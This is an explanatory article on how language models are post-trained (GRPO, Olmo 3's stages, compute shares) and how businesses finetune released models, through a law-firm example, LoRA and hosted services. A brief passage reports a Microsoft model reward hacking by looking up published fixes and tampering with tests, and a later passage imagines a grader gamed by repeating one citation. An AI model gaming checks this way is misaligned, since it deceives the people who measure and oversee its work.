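A program can check the answers to some questions. For example, a model might be asked how much rent remains on a lease that ends on 30 June if the tenant pays £900 a month and moves out on 31 March. The correct answer is three months' rent, or £2,700, and a few lines of code can compare that figure with the model's answer.

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method used for Olmo 3 and by Microsoft, the model answers the same prompt several times. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1.

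| Sampled answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2,700 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| £1,800 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| £3,600 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| £2,700 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

Training then makes every token of the first and last answers somewhat more likely and every token of the other two less likely. PPO, the older algorithm used in Llama 2's training, needs another network to estimate the expected score on a prompt. GRPO uses the group's mean score instead.

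The method assigns credit crudely. If the last answer reached £2,700 through two mistakes that cancelled out, the tokens in both mistakes still get +1. Over many prompts, sound reasoning should reach the right answer more often than flawed reasoning, so these errors in credit tend to average out.

Each update also has a limit. For every token, the training program computes the ratio ρ between its new probability and its probability when the model generated the answer. The objective for a token with advantage A is:

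min( ρ A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

When ε is 0.2, an update stops raising the probability of a token in a correct answer once the token has become 20 percent more likely. This limits how far each update can move the model, while the KL penalty limits its total drift from the starting model. Ettinger and colleagues left the penalty out and saw neither instability nor over-optimisation. Microsoft's published objective also omits it.

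If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, their scores have a standard deviation of zero and the model learns nothing from them. For its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the Olmo team had the model attempt each prompt eight times in advance and dropped the prompts it solved more than 62.5 percent of the time. Microsoft samples a few answers to each problem first and discards the problem if the success rate is too high or too low.

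Developers disagree about whether to divide the advantage by the standard deviation. If one answer in sixteen is right, its advantage is 0.94 without the division and 3.87 with it. If eight of sixteen are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.5 without the division and 1 with it. The division roughly quadruples the advantage in the first case and only doubles it in the second, so very hard and very easy questions get extra weight. Ettinger and colleagues left the division out for this reason, while Microsoft kept it.

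Olmo 3 uses a different checker for each subject. One program compares mathematical answers with a reference, another runs code against test cases, and a third checks whether a reply obeys every stated constraint. General conversation has no such test, so another language model grades those replies from 0 to 1. Apart from the source of the score, training works in nearly the same way as it does with a reward model.

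Training a model to use tools requires an environment to practice in as well as a checker. Microsoft generated more than 150 artificial environments with 130,000 tasks, such as booking travel or managing an inventory. Each environment often had over 50 tools. Microsoft included some tasks that needed no tools, to discourage the model from calling them unnecessarily. For programming, Microsoft began with 102 million public code changes from GitHub. About 4.87 million met its criteria and had a linked problem description, and 265,617 of those became working environments with reliable tests.

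Checkable scores are still open to reward hacking. Microsoft AI caught its model searching the internet and the project's saved history for the published fix, and tampering with the tests. It restricted network access, deleted the project's later history and restored the test files before grading. It acknowledges that some ways of cheating are still hard to rule out, and uses language models to monitor for them.

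### Olmo 3 from stage to stage

Ettinger and colleagues published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for Olmo 3, so readers can follow its scores through each step of post-training. The table shows the scores for Olmo 3 Think 32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, with changes from the previous row in brackets.

| Stage | Data | AIME 2025 | Coding (LiveCodeBench v3) | Exact instructions (IFEval) | Unfamiliar instructions (IFBench) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Safety |
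|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.25 million examples | 66.2 | 75.8 | 83.9 | 37.0 | 69.1 | 64.8 |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs | 70.7 (+4.5) | 81.9 (+6.1) | 80.6 (−3.3) | 34.4 (−2.6) | 78.6 (+9.5) | 65.3 (+0.5) |
| RL, 750 steps (Olmo 3) | 104,869 prompts | 72.5 (+1.8) | 83.5 (+1.6) | 89.0 (+8.4) | 47.6 (+13.2) | 74.2 (−4.4) | 68.8 (+3.5) |
| RL, 2,300 steps (Olmo 3.1) | The same prompts | 78.1 (+5.6) | 83.3 (−0.2) | 93.8 (+4.8) | 68.1 (+20.5) | 69.1 (−5.1) | 83.6 (+14.8) |

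About 42 percent of the SFT examples covered mathematics and science, and about 4 percent covered safety. Many prompts appeared up to 16 times with different answers, so the set contains far fewer than 2.25 million distinct questions.

Each stage helped with different things. DPO improved chat and coding but made the model slightly worse at following exact instructions. Reinforcement learning more than reversed that decline, probably because about 29 percent of its prompts set constraints of this kind, the same share as mathematics. The longer run also erased the model's gain on the chat test, returning the score to exactly where it was after SFT. Safety improved greatly, which seems to be a side effect, since the reinforcement learning prompts had no safety category.

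Repeated runs of the same model vary by about 1.2 points on AlpacaEval and 0.9 on IFEval, so the losses on those tests are probably real. The change of 0.2 on coding could easily be noise.

The scores of the Instruct version of Olmo 3.1, which answers without writing out a long chain of reasoning, followed a different pattern. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 8.2 after SFT to 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after reinforcement learning. Its safety score was already 92.1 after SFT and finished at 89.5. The algorithms and the order of the stages were the same, so how much a stage contributes depends heavily on what the model could do before it.

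### The order of the stages

SFT usually comes first for a practical reason. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five routes: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. All five begin with SFT because without it the models don't put an option number where the later stages and the tests need one.

The order of Olmo 3's post-training stages has some experimental support. Ettinger and colleagues compared four versions of their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten tests. The version trained with SFT alone averaged 70.1. Adding reinforcement learning raised the average to 71.9, and adding DPO instead raised it to 72.7. The full sequence of SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning scored highest, at 74.1. Each result comes from a single run, so the gap between 71.9 and 72.7 means little.

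Microsoft ordered the stages differently. It started reinforcement learning directly from a mid-trained checkpoint that had never been trained on written-out reasoning, and trained three specialist models separately. It then combined the specialists into one model through SFT on their answers, and finished with a short run of reinforcement learning. This order suits Microsoft's aim of having its models develop abilities without imitating other companies' models.

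Amazon's recipe has eight stages, which Chang and colleagues ordered mainly by how easily a model could exploit each reward. Reasoning and code came right after SFT because programs check those answers strictly. Training on a judge's ratings of open-ended writing came last, so that the model had the least time to exploit the judge. Most of the targeted scores rose. Reinforcement learning on instructions added 14.0 points on IFBench, and the final stage added 14.4 on a creative writing test.

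But the order of the stages didn't preserve earlier gains, because every stage changes the same weights. The AIME 2025 score fell from 90.8 to 88.0 during the reasoning stage itself. The score on a web search test rose from 48.6 to 54.0 during the search stage, then fell to 51.4 in the finished model. A developer therefore has to retest earlier skills after each new stage.

### Training for an unknown public

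A developer of a general assistant doesn't know whether the next user is a tenant, a programmer or someone practising Portuguese. Its post-training data have to cover all of them, because improving one skill can weaken another.

Ettinger and colleagues measured this while choosing their SFT data. They trained an earlier OLMo 2 checkpoint on 100,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the run, each time adding at most 100,000 examples of one other kind. Examples of precise instructions raised the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0. Real conversations between users and chatbots, together with similar data, raised the AlpacaEval score from 19.0 to 38.5 but also hurt coding. Almost every dataset helped on some test, so the final mixture included part of each one they tried.

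The same pattern appeared in reinforcement learning. When the team trained the model only on instructions with checkable constraints, it got better at following them and worse at ordinary chat. When the training mixture also included mathematics, code and conversation, the model improved on the constraints and kept its chat score. The law firm can run the same methods on its advice letters and could reasonably accept worse code in exchange for better letters, but a developer can't make that trade on behalf of everyone who uses the model.

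Broad data is of limited use without equally broad tests, because a developer only notices a decline in an ability if it tests for it. The Olmo team tested mathematics, reasoning, coding, instructions, knowledge, chat and safety, plus tool use for the Instruct models. These tests used between 10 and 20 percent of the compute while the team was developing the smaller model. The team also tried promising checkpoints by hand on a set of informal questions. Microsoft added tests of health questions and long documents, had people compare answers side by side, and had independent testers try to provoke unsafe behaviour.

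Test questions can also end up in the training data, which would make a model look more capable than it is. Amazon's team removed 4,187 examples that overlapped with its tests or were suspiciously similar to them. The team cautions that no such filter catches everything.

### Who writes and judges the answers

In 2022, people wrote OpenAI's example answers and ranked its model's output. Since then, developers have shifted much of this work to language models. Ettinger and colleagues used models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek to write most of Olmo 3's reasoning examples, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to create test cases for code. They also used a Qwen model to judge open-ended chat responses during reinforcement learning. Amazon's team commissioned no new human annotation, though the 17 public datasets it used draw partly on earlier human work.

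Companies with more money still pay people to judge a model's answers. Microsoft trained its reward model only on human preferences, which it bought from several outside vendors. Its own staff designed the training environments and reviewed cases that an automatic monitor flagged as possible cheating. Microsoft avoided using other companies' models as teachers because it considers abilities copied from them less robust and harder to steer.

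The developer's staff also make choices that never appear as labelled data, such as which topics to include, what counts as a harmful request, how to weigh politeness against brevity and which checkpoint to release. For Olmo 3, the team removed examples with unclear licences and examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values. When contractors judge answers, the developer writes their instructions and decides how much their judgements count.

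### Post-training's share of the compute

The share of compute that goes into post-training has grown since InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues reported about 65 petaflop/s-days for SFT and reinforcement learning on their largest model, against 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining, or less than 2 percent. (A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day.)

Based on published running times for Olmo 3, a recent model, post-training took an estimated 6 percent of the chip time used to train the 32-billion-parameter version. Building the base model took about 43,000 chip-days. SFT took about 1,500 across four runs, each on 256 chips with a different learning rate. The first reinforcement learning run lasted about five days, or about 1,100 chip-days if it used 224 chips, as the team did later. The additional 21 days of training for Olmo 3.1 raise post-training's share to about 15 percent. These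 estimates leave out DPO, which was small, and the time spent on tests.

O'Reilly Radar's upper estimate for reasoning models, half of all compute, is much higher, but it could still be right for a company that runs reinforcement learning for longer. The Olmo team stopped at 2,300 steps because it ran out of compute, while the model's scores were still improving.

The share also depends on whether compute is measured in chip-hours or in calculations performed. Reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating answers one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's capacity idle. For the larger Olmo model, 20 machines generated answers and 8 trained on them, and those 8 spent 75 percent of their time waiting. The research group Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5 to 20 percent of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and SFT.

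Olmo 3 reports a wider gap. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model ran at about 41 percent of the chips' peak speed, while generating answers ran at about 1 percent in a small benchmark of the reinforcement learning system. Post-training that takes 15 percent of the chip time may therefore account for a much smaller share of the FLOP.

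## How downstream users finetune a released model

The law firm from the lease example starts with a model that somebody else has already turned into an assistant, and only needs it to do one job better. Companies in this position usually want more accurate answers in their own field, output in a fixed format, a house style, lower running costs, shorter waits, or control over where their data goes. Forrester's *the market is finally making fine tuned models happen* adds that finetuning is a way to avoid the unpredictable bills and laborious upgrades that come with cloud-hosted models.

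Suppose the firm wants a draft reply to every tenancy enquiry, formatted like its own letters, and a short record of the key dates for its case system. A lawyer will check each draft before it goes out.

### Writing the test

The firm first has to decide what counts as a good draft. It could set aside 200 past enquiries with the letters its partners approved, and write a checklist: the right deadline, a real citation, every required heading, and no invented lease terms. A program can check the deadline and the headings, but a lawyer has to judge the advice.

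The size of the test limits what the firm can learn from it. If a model gets 160 of 200 drafts right, its true success rate could be from about 74 to 85 percent, so another model that gets 164 right isn't clearly better.

Many companies have no such test. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task in several steps. Fifteen of the teams had no fixed set of test cases and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and trial comparisons. These methods may be good enough for judging a prompt change, which a team can undo in a minute, but they are a weak basis for deciding whether a training run was worth the money.

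### Trying prompts and retrieval

Prompting needs much less up-front investment than finetuning, as O'Reilly notes, so the firm should try it first. The firm gives a strong commercial model its house rules, a few sample letters and the relevant law, runs the 200 enquiries through it, and reads the drafts that fail. If a draft states last year's deposit rule, retrieval can supply the current one. If the prompt already includes the right law and the model still applies it badly or sets it out wrongly, training is more likely to help. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, notes that retrieval also suits material that is too large to fit in the weights.

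Sometimes a longer prompt can replace finetuning. *MCERF* (2026) tested how well models return the exact text of a rule from an engineering rulebook, and scored answers by how many words they shared with the real rule. GPT-4o with retrieval scored 0.61. Finetuning it on 2 percent of the rules raised the score to 0.86, apparently because the model learned the required format. But GPT-4o with all the rules in its prompt scored 0.88 without finetuning, and the newer GPT-5 scored 0.93.

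C3 AI, which sells software for building business applications, reports the opposite experience. In *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models*, Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 97 programming tasks in the company's own programming system, which is largely absent from public training data. With retrieval from the documentation, the models passed 11 percent. As agents with tools for working on C3's platform, they passed 60 to 61 percent but took about two minutes per task. According to the team, the models could find the right pages but weren't fluent enough in the system to use them.

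Small models may also benefit less from retrieval. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) compares finetuning with retrieval on medical licensing questions, using models with 4 billion parameters. The medically finetuned model did better than a general model with retrieval, and retrieval from a textbook-style collection gave neither model a significant improvement.

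*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 clinical studies and recommends finetuning for narrow classification, retrieval for following guidelines, and a combination of the two for complex work. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is poor because the review rates 25 of the studies at high risk of bias and only one at low risk.

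### Collecting examples

If prompting doesn't work well enough, the firm can finetune the model on its 3,000 or so past letters. It keeps the 200 test letters out of training and sets aside another 300 for adjusting the settings, which leaves about 2,500. Someone has to remove clients' names, discard letters that rely on repealed rules, and match each remaining letter with the enquiry and lease behind it. If a letter includes facts from a phone call that isn't in the file, training on it rewards the model for producing facts that aren't in its input.

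The number of examples needed varies widely. In the peer-reviewed paper *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to fill in database fields from medical reports. The model matched a second human annotator after training on 43 to 100 reports, depending on the type of report. By contrast, a Walmart team used 21,000 labelled survey responses to train a classifier with 16 topics.

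An unbalanced set of examples can do more harm than a small one. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model finetuned on about 220 examples to produce structured assessments of transcripts. All of its outputs were valid JSON, a standard machine-readable format, compared with 85 to 95 percent for prompted models. But in the "Disposition" field, the model wrote "Pass" in all 53 test cases. Its accuracy on that field was still 90.6 percent, because "Pass" was the correct answer in that share of the cases. The developers had added 20 artificial borderline examples for a different field, and the model made no mistakes on that one.

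The firm could run into the same problem if nine in ten of its letters tell tenants they have no claim. It would need to add more examples of successful claims and report test results for those cases separately.

### Choosing a starting model

Before it trains a model, the firm should run its test on several whose terms allow training. A label such as "medical" or "legal" is a poor guide. Liu and colleagues tested two models that other teams had finetuned for medicine, and on average these models filled in every field correctly for only 39 and 17 percent of reports. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of similar size, did so for 56 percent. Both medical models had done well on medical questions, but copying facts from a report into fixed fields is a different task.

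### Full finetuning and LoRA

In full finetuning, every weight can change, as in the developer's own runs. The main obstacle is memory. In the lecture slides *Finetuning and Adaptation*, Minneker (2026) puts the requirement for a 65-billion-parameter model at about 780 gigabytes, or 12 bytes per weight. A common arrangement uses two bytes for the weight, two for its gradient, and eight for two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps.

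Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and trains a correction made from two much thinner matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + BA

Take a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and a rank of 16. A then has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, while B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. When a list of 4,096 numbers reaches this part of the network, A reduces it to 16 numbers and B expands those to 4,096 again. The network adds the result to the output of W₀. Only the values in A and B change during training:

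- Full finetuning trains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 values.
- LoRA at rank 16 trains (16 × 4,096) + (4,096 × 16) = 131,072 values, or 0.78 percent as many.

BA has the same dimensions as W₀, so every entry of W can still change, but not independently, because the whole correction depends on just 16 numbers computed from the input. LoRA therefore works best when a new task needs only a few kinds of adjustment. Minneker cites research that found many tasks are like this.

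Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly like the released one until the first update.

A typical 7-billion-parameter model might have 128 such matrices, four in each of 32 layers. At rank 16, LoRA would train about 16.8 million values in total, equal to 0.24 percent of the model's weight count. At two bytes each, they take up 34 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the full model. The firm could keep one file of these values, called an adapter, for tenancy law and another for employment law, and use both with one copy of the model. It could also add BA to W₀ permanently and get an ordinary checkpoint of the original size.

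LoRA reduces memory use much more than it reduces computation. Every token still passes through the whole model, and the training program must work backwards through the frozen matrices to reach A and B. Of the six operations per weight and token in ordinary training, LoRA avoids only about two. For the 65-billion-parameter model, Minneker gives a memory requirement of about 160 gigabytes with LoRA, or 48 if the frozen weights are also stored in four bits each. A single large GPU can hold 48 gigabytes.

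*End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning* describes a finetuning run of typical size. Researchers trained a model at rank 16 on 450 emergency department records, which two clinicians had checked. Three passes through the data took about six hours.

Poorly chosen settings can still ruin a run. Liu and colleagues found that the rank and the number of passes made little difference, but the learning rate had a large effect. Their model averaged 89.3 percent at a learning rate of 0.0001, 5.0 percent at ten times that rate, and 80.3 percent at a tenth of it. The firm can use its 300 spare letters to catch this kind of failure before it uses the real test.

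### Training with the firm's own grader

The firm can train on its past letters to get more like them, or use reinforcement learning with a grader it writes itself to get better ones. The grader might give a draft 0.4 points for the correct deadline, 0.3 for a citation that appears in a legal database, 0.2 for the required headings and 0.1 for listing missing documents. As with Olmo 3, training then makes drafts that score above the average for their enquiry more likely and those that score below it less likely.

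This grader can also be reward hacked. The model could earn the citation points by citing the same well-known housing statute in every letter, since that statute is always in the database. The firm would have to check whether the citation supports the advice, which probably requires another language model as a judge.

Delgoshaie and colleagues at C3 AI used a judge of this kind. They gathered questions that their model kept answering badly and wrote a rubric covering answer structure, the platform's syntax, and the correct methods and parameters. A language model scored each answer against the rubric, and the team trained the model on those scores with GRPO. The model's result on held-out questions rose from 65 to 83 percent. The team says that defining a correct answer was the hardest part, and that vague criteria produced scores too noisy to learn from.

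An automated judge's scores need an independent check. *Development and expert evaluation of a culturally adapted large language model* warns that such a judge may favour answers that match its own interpretation of the rubric, even if experts wouldn't. The same training also added 6 to 8 points on C3's programming tasks, which is stronger evidence because unit tests check whether the code works.

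### The same losses for a different purpose

Downstream finetuning doesn't require a new loss function. Minneker writes the finetuning loss in the same form as the supervised loss for turning a base model into an assistant. The firm could take the training code that the Allen Institute for AI published for Olmo 3 and replace the institute's data with its own letters. The two runs would differ in what goes into them and in what the people running them will accept.

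| | Olmo 3's developer | The law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2.25 million examples, including mathematics, code, chat and safety | 2,500 letters on tenancy law |
| Test | Many public benchmarks, plus informal questions | 200 past enquiries and a checklist |
| Side effects it can tolerate | Few, because any user may need any skill | Worse code or poetry, but not more wrong deadlines |

The firm still has reason to run a few tests outside tenancy law, because finetuning can also weaken abilities and refusals that the firm took for granted.

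### Comparing the result with a prompted model

The firm should compare its trained model with the best prompted model it could use instead, because almost any training run looks good when compared only with the starting model. The table gives the percentage of reports for which Liu and colleagues' models filled in every field correctly.

| Type of report | Training reports | Second human annotator | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | GPT-4, prompted | Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA |
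|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast pathology | 391 | 75.5 | 42.9 | 84.0 | 91.5 |
| Kidney pathology | 95 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 80.6 | 87.5 |
| Prostate MRI | 172 | 83.1 | 28.5 | 93.1 | 91.5 |
| Bone marrow pathology | 289 | 85.8 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 89.4 |
| Average | | 81.9 | 55.8 | 86.1 | 90.0 |

Finetuning raised the small model's score by 34 points on average, but the finetuned model beat GPT-4 by only 4 points and lost to it on prostate scans. GPT-4 was already old by 2025, and the team gave it prompts they had refined on open models. The reference labels came from the first annotator, so a model trained on that person's labels could also have learned their habits. A frontier model from 2026 with good prompts might well close the gap.

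The study's case for finetuning is stronger on cost and control. Each run took one to three hours on a single GPU and cost $0.80 to $2.40. A hospital can keep the finished model on its own machines, where no supplier can change it during a research project.

The evidence for finetuning is better when the goal is style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is a preregistered study in which models wrote short passages in the style of well-known authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro first worked from detailed instructions and examples. The researchers then finetuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Readers compared the models' passages with passages by writers who had postgraduate training, without knowing who or what had written them.

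Readers with the same training chose the prompted text as closer to the author's style about 29 percent of the time, going by the study's odds ratios, and the finetuned text 74 percent of the time. On writing quality, they chose the prompted text about 27 percent of the time and the finetuned text 58 percent. The median cost was $81 per author, and results were no better for authors with more text to train on. However, the models date from 2024 and the passages were no longer than 450 words. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a companion study, reports that finetuning took 583 times as many tokens as prompting.

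Imitating the firm's letters is less ambitious than imitating a prize-winning novelist's prose, but the result suggests that examples in a prompt may not fully capture a house style.

C3 AI also reports a clear gain over prompting. Its trained model, Narwhal, has 27 billion parameters and passed 74 percent of 97 programming tasks, taking under a second on each. The margin of error is about 9 points either way, so Narwhal's lead over the agents that passed 60 percent is probably real, but its size is uncertain. C3 AI sells services in this area, wrote the test itself, and doesn't say whether it kept the test functions out of the training data. The difference in speed is harder to dispute, and the agents' two minutes per task is far too long for a tool that completes code as a programmer types.

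### Running costs and data control

Whether a finetuned model saves money depends mostly on how heavily it is used. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) compares its authors' own contract-reading model with several frontier models on 24 contracts. When the model processed the contracts together, it cost $0.018 per document, against $0.149 to $0.258 for the frontier models. Processing them one at a time raised the cost to $0.147, about the same as the cheapest frontier model. Batching also increased the average time per document from roughly 100 seconds to 314. At similar prices, a firm sending 300 letters a month would save at most $72 a month, less than the cost of having a lawyer check training data for an afternoon.

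Labelling can cost far more than computing. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) reports that the Walmart team's finetuned classifier scored 96 out of 100 on F1, a measure that counts both missed and mistaken labels, while prompted GPT-3.5 scored 79. The team estimated that labelling cost about $11,000, while prompting cost $16 for 10,000 responses. Even if running the classifier were free, it would need to process almost 7 million responses before it cost less than prompting. A newer prompted model might have provided much of the accuracy gain over GPT-3.5 without the labels.

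Sorting large volumes of text into categories is a better candidate for finetuning. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that on one set of fixed categories, small finetuned classifiers matched or beat prompted language models, responded 3 to 10 times faster, and cost about a hundredth as much at scale. On film reviews, the prompted models were only marginally more accurate.

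The firm may care more about confidentiality than about a few cents per letter. If it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it doesn't have to send clients' documents to another company. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) cautions that running a model locally doesn't guarantee privacy, which also depends on logs, disk security and usage reports sent to software suppliers. An open model that hasn't been finetuned would also keep the data in-house. Finetuning helps mainly by making a small model that fits on the firm's own hardware good enough to use.

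### Deployment and the next starting model

The firm could use its finetuned model for routine deposit questions and a larger commercial model for unusual disputes. Pan and colleagues interviewed five teams that used supervised finetuning, and four of them combined their finetuned models with off-the-shelf ones.

The firm should also save the drafts that its lawyers correct, since those show where the model fails and can become new training examples.

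After some months, a better starting model will probably appear. The old adapter won't work properly with it, because training fitted BA to the old W₀. The firm has to train again and rerun its test, which should also include the new model with a good prompt, in case training is no longer necessary. Several teams told Pan and colleagues that they stayed with prompting partly because retraining after a model changes is expensive. Forrester instead counts laborious upgrades against hosted models. Both complaints are reasonable, because a company that relies on a hosted model may have to rewrite its prompts when the supplier replaces it, while a company with its own checkpoint can delay the change but has more work to do when it comes.

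C3 AI's team has changed its starting model five times and says that performance on its own tasks improved each time without any other change to its continued pretraining. It could do this because it could reuse its data, tests and training code. Those usually cost much more than the final run, so the firm should look after its 200 test enquiries more carefully than any single adapter.

### How many organisations finetune

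Most organisations that use language models don't seem to finetune them. Pan and colleagues, at UC Berkeley and elsewhere, found that 14 of the 20 agent teams they studied used models without further training. Two of those 14 said existing models already met their needs. Five other teams used supervised finetuning, three of them only for selected clients, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. Three of the four teams with strict limits on response time had trained a model, which fits C3 AI's experience.

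DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, got similar results in its 2024–2025 survey, in which 73 percent of respondents didn't finetune, 16 percent finetuned models they hosted themselves and 12 percent used a managed service. Neither sample represents organisations in general, because Pan and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts and DataTalks.Club surveyed a community already interested in the subject.

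Both sets of figures also predate the growth in companies' use of open-weight models during 2026. At the American telephone company AT&T, open models accounted for 20 percent of AI use in May and later for 40 percent, according to The Indian Express' *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*. Infostart, a Hungarian news site relaying the Financial Times, reports that AT&T is aiming for 70 percent within a year and finetunes open models on its own data. Andy Markus, the company's chief data and AI officer, says they match or beat closed models on the tasks it uses them for.

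One of them, OTel, helps find the causes of network faults, as Mint's *Why AT&T Is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI* describes. Training it was a much larger job than the law firm's. TelecomTV's *AT&T unveils new open telco AI model* gives more than 400 billion tokens for the second version, and Chen (2026), in *AMD advances telecom AI with AT&T and Microsoft*, gives more than a trillion for the whole training pipeline.

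But a company can use open models without training them, so AT&T's 40 percent doesn't measure finetuning, and neither do its savings. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026) attributes cuts of up to 56 percent on coding and some other tasks to software that sends each query to a cheaper model. Mint reports savings of 80 to 90 percent in certain applications from replacing closed models with open ones. AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day, so even a small difference in price per token can justify work that would never pay for itself at the law firm.

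## Which models and checkpoints developers let others train

AT&T can train open models because their developers published the weights. If a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, nobody else can train the model unless the developer offers a training service, directly or through a cloud company. The developer also chooses which checkpoint to offer, which limits what a downstream user can change.

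| What the developer offers | What the user gets | What usually stays hidden | What that rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted training on uploaded examples | A private version of an assistant, reached over the internet | The weights, the developer's data and the earlier checkpoints | Running the model elsewhere, or keeping it after the developer retires it |
| Post-trained weights | An assistant as a file | The developer's data, its reward models and the earlier checkpoints | Removing or repeating one stage of the post-training |
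| Base weights | A text predictor as a file | The pretraining data and the earlier checkpoints | Changing the mixture of data in pretraining or mid-training |
| Earlier checkpoints with some of the developer's data | A choice of starting points, and data to mix with the user's own | The rest of the developer's data | Reproducing the developer's whole run |

### Hosted training on uploaded examples

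With a hosted service, the law firm would upload a file of enquiries paired with letters, choose a model from a list and adjust a few settings. The provider would run the training and give the firm a private model name to use in its requests. The firm would need no chips of its own, but it would have to send its clients' enquiries to the provider for as long as it used the model. It also couldn't use a training method that the provider didn't support, and it could find out what the training changed only by asking the model questions.

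Some developers let customers finetune models whose weights they don't publish. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, reported in May that Google still offered managed finetuning of Gemini through its Vertex AI cloud service, and Anthropic offered it for Claude through Amazon Bedrock. He doesn't name the versions, so customers would need to check whether these services include the newest models.

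Other hosted services do give customers the finetuned weights. Crusoe, a cloud company, lets customers pick an open-weight model from its library and train it on their own data. According to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026), customers can download the finetuned weights and run them anywhere. Crusoe can allow this because the original weights were already public.

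### OpenAI's closure of self-serve finetuning

In a 2025 report for businesses, OpenAI compared an ordinary GPT model to a suit bought in a shop and finetuning to having it tailored. The following year it began closing its finetuning service, in three steps that OpenAI lists in its developer documentation:

- On 7 May 2026, it barred organisations that had never run a finetuning job.
- On 2 July 2026, it barred those that hadn't used a finetuned model in the previous 60 days.
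- From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers won't be able to create new jobs either.

Existing finetuned models will remain usable until OpenAI retires their base models. "Base model" here means the released model that the customer finetuned, such as GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had already post-trained.

That assurance has given customers little protection. By August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for finetuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that on 14 January 2027 it would retire GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with all their finetuned versions. A customer that finetunes GPT-4.1 on 5 January will therefore be able to use the result for only nine days.

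OpenAI gave three months' notice in the October announcement. Its stated minimum for generally available models is six months, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It recommends the newer GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models, and says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model.

In an email to customers quoted by Sawers, OpenAI explained the closure by saying that it was seeing fewer uses that required finetuning, because newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better and prompt-based approaches "are now cheaper and faster". This fits the engineering rulebook test, in which GPT-5 with all the rules in its prompt beat a finetuned GPT-4o.

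But OpenAI had also limited what customers could train. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on the company's forum, one developer pointed out that supervised finetuning was available only for GPT-4.1 variants and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini. These models date from April 2025. By May 2026, customers were choosing between a finetuned year-old model and GPT-5.5 with a good prompt. Many would sensibly have picked GPT-5.5, even if finetuning it would have worked better still. The fall in demand is therefore weak evidence that finetuning had stopped being useful.

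Customers suspected other motives. Another developer in the same discussion thought OpenAI had no computing power to spare, and *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* speculates that the company wanted to save money. Neither customer had inside information. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant whom Sawers quotes, also points to cost, saying that finetuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users. His explanation is compatible with OpenAI's, since a company can more easily close an expensive service when fewer people need it.

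In *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness*, Breunig (2026) argues that the large laboratories increasingly train their models to work with their own harnesses, which makes the models less adaptable. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its work. Breunig describes a programmer who struggled to make GPT behave as he wanted in Pi, an open-source harness. A customer who can't finetune a model has fewer ways to correct a mismatch like this.

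### Tinker and Inkling

Thinking Machines offers customers more control than OpenAI's service did. It launched its hosted training service, Tinker, in October 2025 with open models from other developers. *Fine-Tuning Simplified* lists pretrained Qwen3 and Llama 3 models among the first models, and InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) mentions a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters.

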